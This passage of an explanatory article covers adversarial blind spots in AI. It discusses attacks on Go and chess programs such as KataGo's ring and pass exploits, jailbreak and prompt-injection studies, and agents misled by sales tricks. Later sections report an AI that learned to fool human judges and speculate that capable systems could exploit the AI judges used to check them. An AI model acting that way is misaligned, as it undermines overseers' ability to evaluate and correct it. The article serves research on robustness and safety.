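|---|---|---|---|
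| 500,000 random games | 99.6% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| 10 million random games | 97.2% | 54.1% | 67.3% |
| 16 million human games | about 38% | about 6% | 10.7% |
| The same, after a random opening | 86.4% | 24.5% | 49.5% |

The illegal-move attack worked better in every case, and the board-error attack did worse than playing at random. If the model chose its moves using the board that the probe reads, corrupting that board should have been an effective way to cause illegal replies. Even when the board-error attack succeeded against the model trained on 10 million random games, the model's illegal reply was legal on the probe's board only 14% of the time.

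Training the models to keep a readable board as well as predict moves made almost no difference. The readable board and the move prediction seem to depend on largely separate parts of the model's internal activity. A researcher may therefore find an accurate description of the situation inside a system that still acts as if it had misread it. Diagnosing a blind spot requires knowing which description the system uses to choose its actions. The experiment doesn't rule out that the models use another internal board that this kind of probe can't read. The board-error attack also counts errors on all 64 squares, including many squares that don't affect whether the next move is legal.

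The last two rows of the table also show that a test on familiar positions can mislead. The model trained on human games looked fairly reliable until random openings led to games unlike those it had learned from.

Randomising their choices didn't protect the models. When the model trained on human games chose among its four most likely options instead of always taking the top one, the illegal-move attack's success rate rose from about 38% to 65%. Some of this rise came from the sampling itself, since the success rate of random legal moves also rose, from 11% to 25%. But the model's vulnerability clearly didn't come from its predictability.

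### Exploits that need both weaknesses

A misjudged position is of no use to an attacker who can't reach it. Leaving aside wins by ordinary good play, the attacker's chances are

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{reach a misjudged position}) \times P(\text{win} \mid \text{position reached})$$

How often the attacker reaches a position that the victim misjudges depends mostly on how well it predicts the victim. How often it wins from there depends mostly on how badly the victim misjudges the position. A win rate of 6% could mean that the attacker rarely reaches such a position but always wins from it, or that it always reaches one but rarely wins. We can therefore learn little about Leela Zero's judgement from the ring adversary's results against it until someone also tests the positions.

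Small errors in prediction can compound quickly. Suppose an attacker has to guess ten replies in a row correctly. If it guesses each one correctly 95% of the time, it succeeds in 60% of games. At 75%, it succeeds in only 6%. Real attacks can usually recover from a wrong guess, so they are less fragile than this.

Wang and colleagues measured how much better prediction helped the pass attack against an unchanged victim, KataGo using 8 visits a move. The adversary won 15% of games when it treated KataGo as if it didn't search, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. KataGo had the same tendency to pass too early in both cases, but the adversary needed accurate predictions to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues found that the atari adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 13% when it played without its tree search. Removing the search took away its ability to plan its own moves as well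 as to predict its opponent's, so prediction explains only part of the drop.

An attack needs less steering when the positions its target misjudges are more common. The chess model trained on 10 million random games gave an illegal reply about two thirds of the time when its opponent played random legal moves, and 97% of the time when the opponent chose moves with the model's replies in mind. In You Shall Not Pass, an opponent that moved at random almost never won, while the trained adversary won 86% of the time.

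Making the victim harder to predict can therefore stop an attack without correcting the misjudgement, which another attacker could still exploit. The classification below is based on which repair would remove the loss and, as before, counts a system's evaluations as part of its perception.

| Exploit | Main weakness | Deciding test | Repair that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors bot | Predictable choice | Randomise: equal thirds remove the whole loss | Playing each option a third of the time |
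| Poker hands lumped into buckets | Both | Improve the choice rule but keep the buckets: only part of the loss disappears | Better mixing, plus finer distinctions or re-solving during play |
| Pass attack | Blind spot, reached by prediction | Position alone: the network expects to win when it is about to lose | Modest search; a rule against early passing blocks the attack but leaves the misjudgement |
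| Cyclic attack | Blind spot, reached by prediction | Position alone, and breaking the ring | Training on ring positions stops known versions; no complete repair yet |
| Gift attack | Blind spot, reached by prediction | Change the superko rule: the network's judgement stays the same | Deeper search, or training on gift positions |
| Robot contests | Blind spot, found by training against the victim | Hide the opponent: the victim recovers | Retraining stops the known adversary, but new ones succeed |
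| Altered images | Blind spot | Change details that leave the correct label the same: the classifier's label changes | Adversarial training, which gives partial protection |

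## Could blind spots let people beat more capable AI systems?

Pelrine's wins over KataGo raise the possibility that people could beat an AI system that outperforms them at almost everything if they can lead it into a situation it misjudges. This could work because good average performance doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case, and an opponent who can steer events can look for that case.

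Wang and colleagues argue mainly for the first step. They conclude that "improvements in capabilities do not always translate into adequate robustness" and call for more work on defences. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit whose researchers helped to develop the Go attack, went further in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), arguing that even AI powerful enough to transform society would probably be exploitable. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before such AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. These are subjective estimates, and "solve" means only that attackers can't in practice cause a catastrophe.

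FAR.AI presents this as a danger because hostile states and other AI systems could exploit the same weaknesses. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), says the Go results "might superficially suggest" that people will keep important advantages over AI, but he thinks the more important lesson is that we don't fully understand the systems we build.

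### Is a program superhuman if an amateur can beat it?

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that Go AIs probably aren't superhuman because people can beat them. One commenter objected that people had only carried out a strategy that a KataGo-style program found with a large computing budget. The poster compared this to ordinary preparation, arguing that someone who beats the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with an opening idea from a computer has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter replied that if the preparation involved millions of queries to a simulator of Carlsen, it would be "pretty borderline" who had won.

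Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, now calls such programs "typically superhuman". David Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both descriptions fit the evidence, since even the world's top-ranked player needed a two-stone handicap to win a match against KataGo by ordinary play. Whether people could repeat Pelrine's success against other AI systems depends more on whether they could prepare as he did than on which description is used.

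### What the attackers had in their favour

KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it. Wang and colleagues chose this setup because companies commonly train a model and then run it with fixed weights. All copies of such a model share its blind spots until the developer replaces it. A system that kept learning might be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while attackers are still looking for an exploit. But attackers would have some influence over what such a system learns, as they do with a classifier that adapts to incoming pictures.

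The adversary could also practise against an exact copy of KataGo. People can download many language models too, but a company, or an AI system acting against people, could keep its weights private and limit queries. Secrecy offers only partial protection if different systems share a flaw. The Go program FineArt is closed-source, yet people have beaten it with the ring attack discovered on KataGo. FineArt probably works on similar principles to KataGo, though, and a much more capable AI might not resemble any system people could practise against. They might have only its weaker predecessors, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, an attack that worked on an early KataGo network worked poorly on later ones.

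The attack took about a seventh as much computing as KataGo's own training. A research group could afford this for a Go program, but the same fraction of a leading language model's training would be far more expensive. Governments and large companies might still pay for it.

Go's exact rules also helped the adversary, because every practice game had a clear result from which it could learn reliably. A single captured ring could decide the game, leaving KataGo no chance to recover. In the wider world, an attacker may not know whether a trick worked, and a capable system could often recover from one mistake. But Go also limits the attacker to at most 361 places to put a stone each turn, while outside a game there are far more ways to create a situation that a system has never encountered.

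Finally, the adversary could lose any number of games at no cost beyond computing time. Suppose each attempt to exploit a system succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure ends the attacker's chances with probability $c$, for example because the system notices and responds. If nothing else changes between attempts, the probability of eventually succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p + c\,(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.06$, about the ring adversary's win rate against Leela Zero, the results are as follows.

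| Chance that a failure ends the attempts | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 6% |

An unreliable exploit is therefore useful mainly when people can try again after it fails. Someone trying to fool a chatbot can usually start a new conversation, but people in a serious conflict with a more capable AI might get only one attempt.

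### A machine found the weakness

KataGo has been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals use it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its misjudgement of rings until their program discovered it. This suggests people might not find such weaknesses without help, even after years of using a system.

The program that found the ring attack was itself a weak Go player, so people might be able to use a fairly weak AI to find flaws in a stronger one, as long as the weaker AI could practise against something similar enough. Once it had found a flaw, people might be able to exploit it without the AI's help. FAR.AI reports that a Go player on its team adapted the ring attack to Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error.

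### Could a capable system find its own blind spots?

A capable AI system could be even better placed to look for its own flaws than the Go attackers were. If it had access to its own weights, it could practise against unlimited copies of itself, and failed attempts would use only computing time. FAR.AI suggests that an exploitable system with good intentions might not be dangerous if it could repair itself. FAR.AI also expects spending on defence to rise once much of the economy depends on AI, and expects AI to make defence research cheaper.

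FAR.AI compares this with the history of cryptography. For decades, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny. Defence against AI exploits could reach a similar turning point, but attackers would also benefit from better AI. FAR.AI considers it plausible that AI systems in 2040 will resist attacks from 2020 but be vulnerable to newer ones.

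KataGo's history supports the more pessimistic view, since new attacks succeeded after nine rounds of training against earlier ones. But KataGo can't study its own mistakes or redesign its network. A system that could do both might find a general solution instead of learning to handle one kind of ring at a time.

### People have blind spots too

Intelligence doesn't protect people from manipulation. FAR.AI gives the example of cults, whose members have lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. It also suggests that people may have their own adversarial examples, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain as they can a neural network. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), cited by Tseng and colleagues, found that subtle changes to images influence human as well as machine perception.

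AI training has already exposed some human blind spots by accident. In one case that FAR.AI mentions, a system learned during training to fool human judges by appearing to grasp an object without grasping it. AI systems are also becoming more persuasive, according to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

A widely used AI system could look for weaknesses in people by trying different approaches on many of them, even though nobody can copy a person and practise against the copy millions of times. An approach that exploits a common weakness would work on more than one person, although people do warn one another about tricks.

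Training an AI system against another AI that stands in for a human judge matches the conditions of the Go attack more closely. Developers use such judges to score a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards whatever scores well. The system gets a clear result for every attempt, and failures have almost no consequences. FAR.AI is mainly concerned that systems will exploit the AI tools people use to train and check them. Developers can correct a judge with new human feedback, but judges trained this way have still given high scores to gibberish. Blind spots could therefore also help the more capable side, including by weakening the tools people would use to find its flaws.

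### Was Go a favourable case for robustness?

Tseng and colleagues give several reasons why a robust Go program should have been easier to build than other robust AI systems. Go programs play far better than people on average, whereas image classifiers and language models had struggled to surpass people. The rules of Go limit what an attacker can do, and because the game is adversarial, training for strong play should also train a program to resist opponents. The researchers also knew which attack to defend against first. All their defences still failed against new attacks, and they expect robustness to be harder in more open-ended settings.

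This is strong evidence against the view that blind spots disappear as average skill improves. It is weaker evidence about how common or serious they will be in other systems, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. FAR.AI expected chess programs to be harder to exploit, because search with hand-written rules is already enough for superhuman chess. A general-purpose system also learns from much more varied material than self-play, and a user can warn it about a trick.

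### Do general-purpose systems become harder to fool?

If robustness improves more slowly than capability, the gap between a system's average and worst performance will widen. In 2023, FAR.AI proposed measuring both trends. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare them, but these studies measure how easily people or environments can mislead a model. Such failures don't always come from a blind spot. For example, a model may interpret a harmful request correctly and still comply with it.

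The UK AI Security Institute broke through the safeguards of every system it tested. In a public competition, capability, measured by a test of advanced science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Some safeguards did improve. One system took an expert about 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

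The Institute's Xander Davies attributes most of this progress to companies' investment in defences, not to smarter models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two attacks on the same model. The team needed about five hours to obtain prohibited biological information, which the developer had put much more effort into protecting, but only about 10 minutes to obtain other harmful material. Davies adds that attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defences have improved.

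Agents, models that carry out tasks using tools and outside information, show a similarly weak trend. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition to mislead agents with instructions planted in the material they read. More capable models were slightly harder to mislead, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have arisen by chance. A model's family and training mattered more.

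*INFUSE* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from newer or more capable models. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4, but in only 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. An attack on a weak model may sometimes fail because the model can't carry out the attacker's instructions.

Ordinary errors can mislead agents even without an attacker. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of ten models by removing information, adding irrelevant material or replacing correct details with false ones. Scores fell by an average of 22% on one set of tasks and 26% on another. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but the overall link between capability and the size of the drop was weak and not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models with nearly equal capability scores lost 4%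 and 47% on the same tasks.

In a closer study of one model, a false description of a tool did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran without an error message, so the agent had no sign that it had misunderstood the tool. KataGo also gets little warning in a ring attack.

The clearest evidence that capability helps comes from simulated online shops. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the best product for a user, then introduced common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and costs that appear late, without changing the products. Across five model families, the share of purchases that were the best product fell from 78.6% to 17.3%. The table shows how often three OpenAI models still chose the best product in one of these shops.

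| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.7% | 90.0% |

Newer models and longer reasoning both helped, but the improvement disappeared in a much larger shop with more than 2,000 products. GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort chose the best product 90% of the time without the sales techniques, but never in 50 attempts with them. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product.

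This failure seems to lie mostly in how the agent searches and decides. When Li and colleagues had the same model follow a procedure of pinning down the user's goal before browsing and checking its choice before buying, its success rate in the large shop rose from 0% to 80% without retraining. The procedure requires a capable model, since the smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with it.
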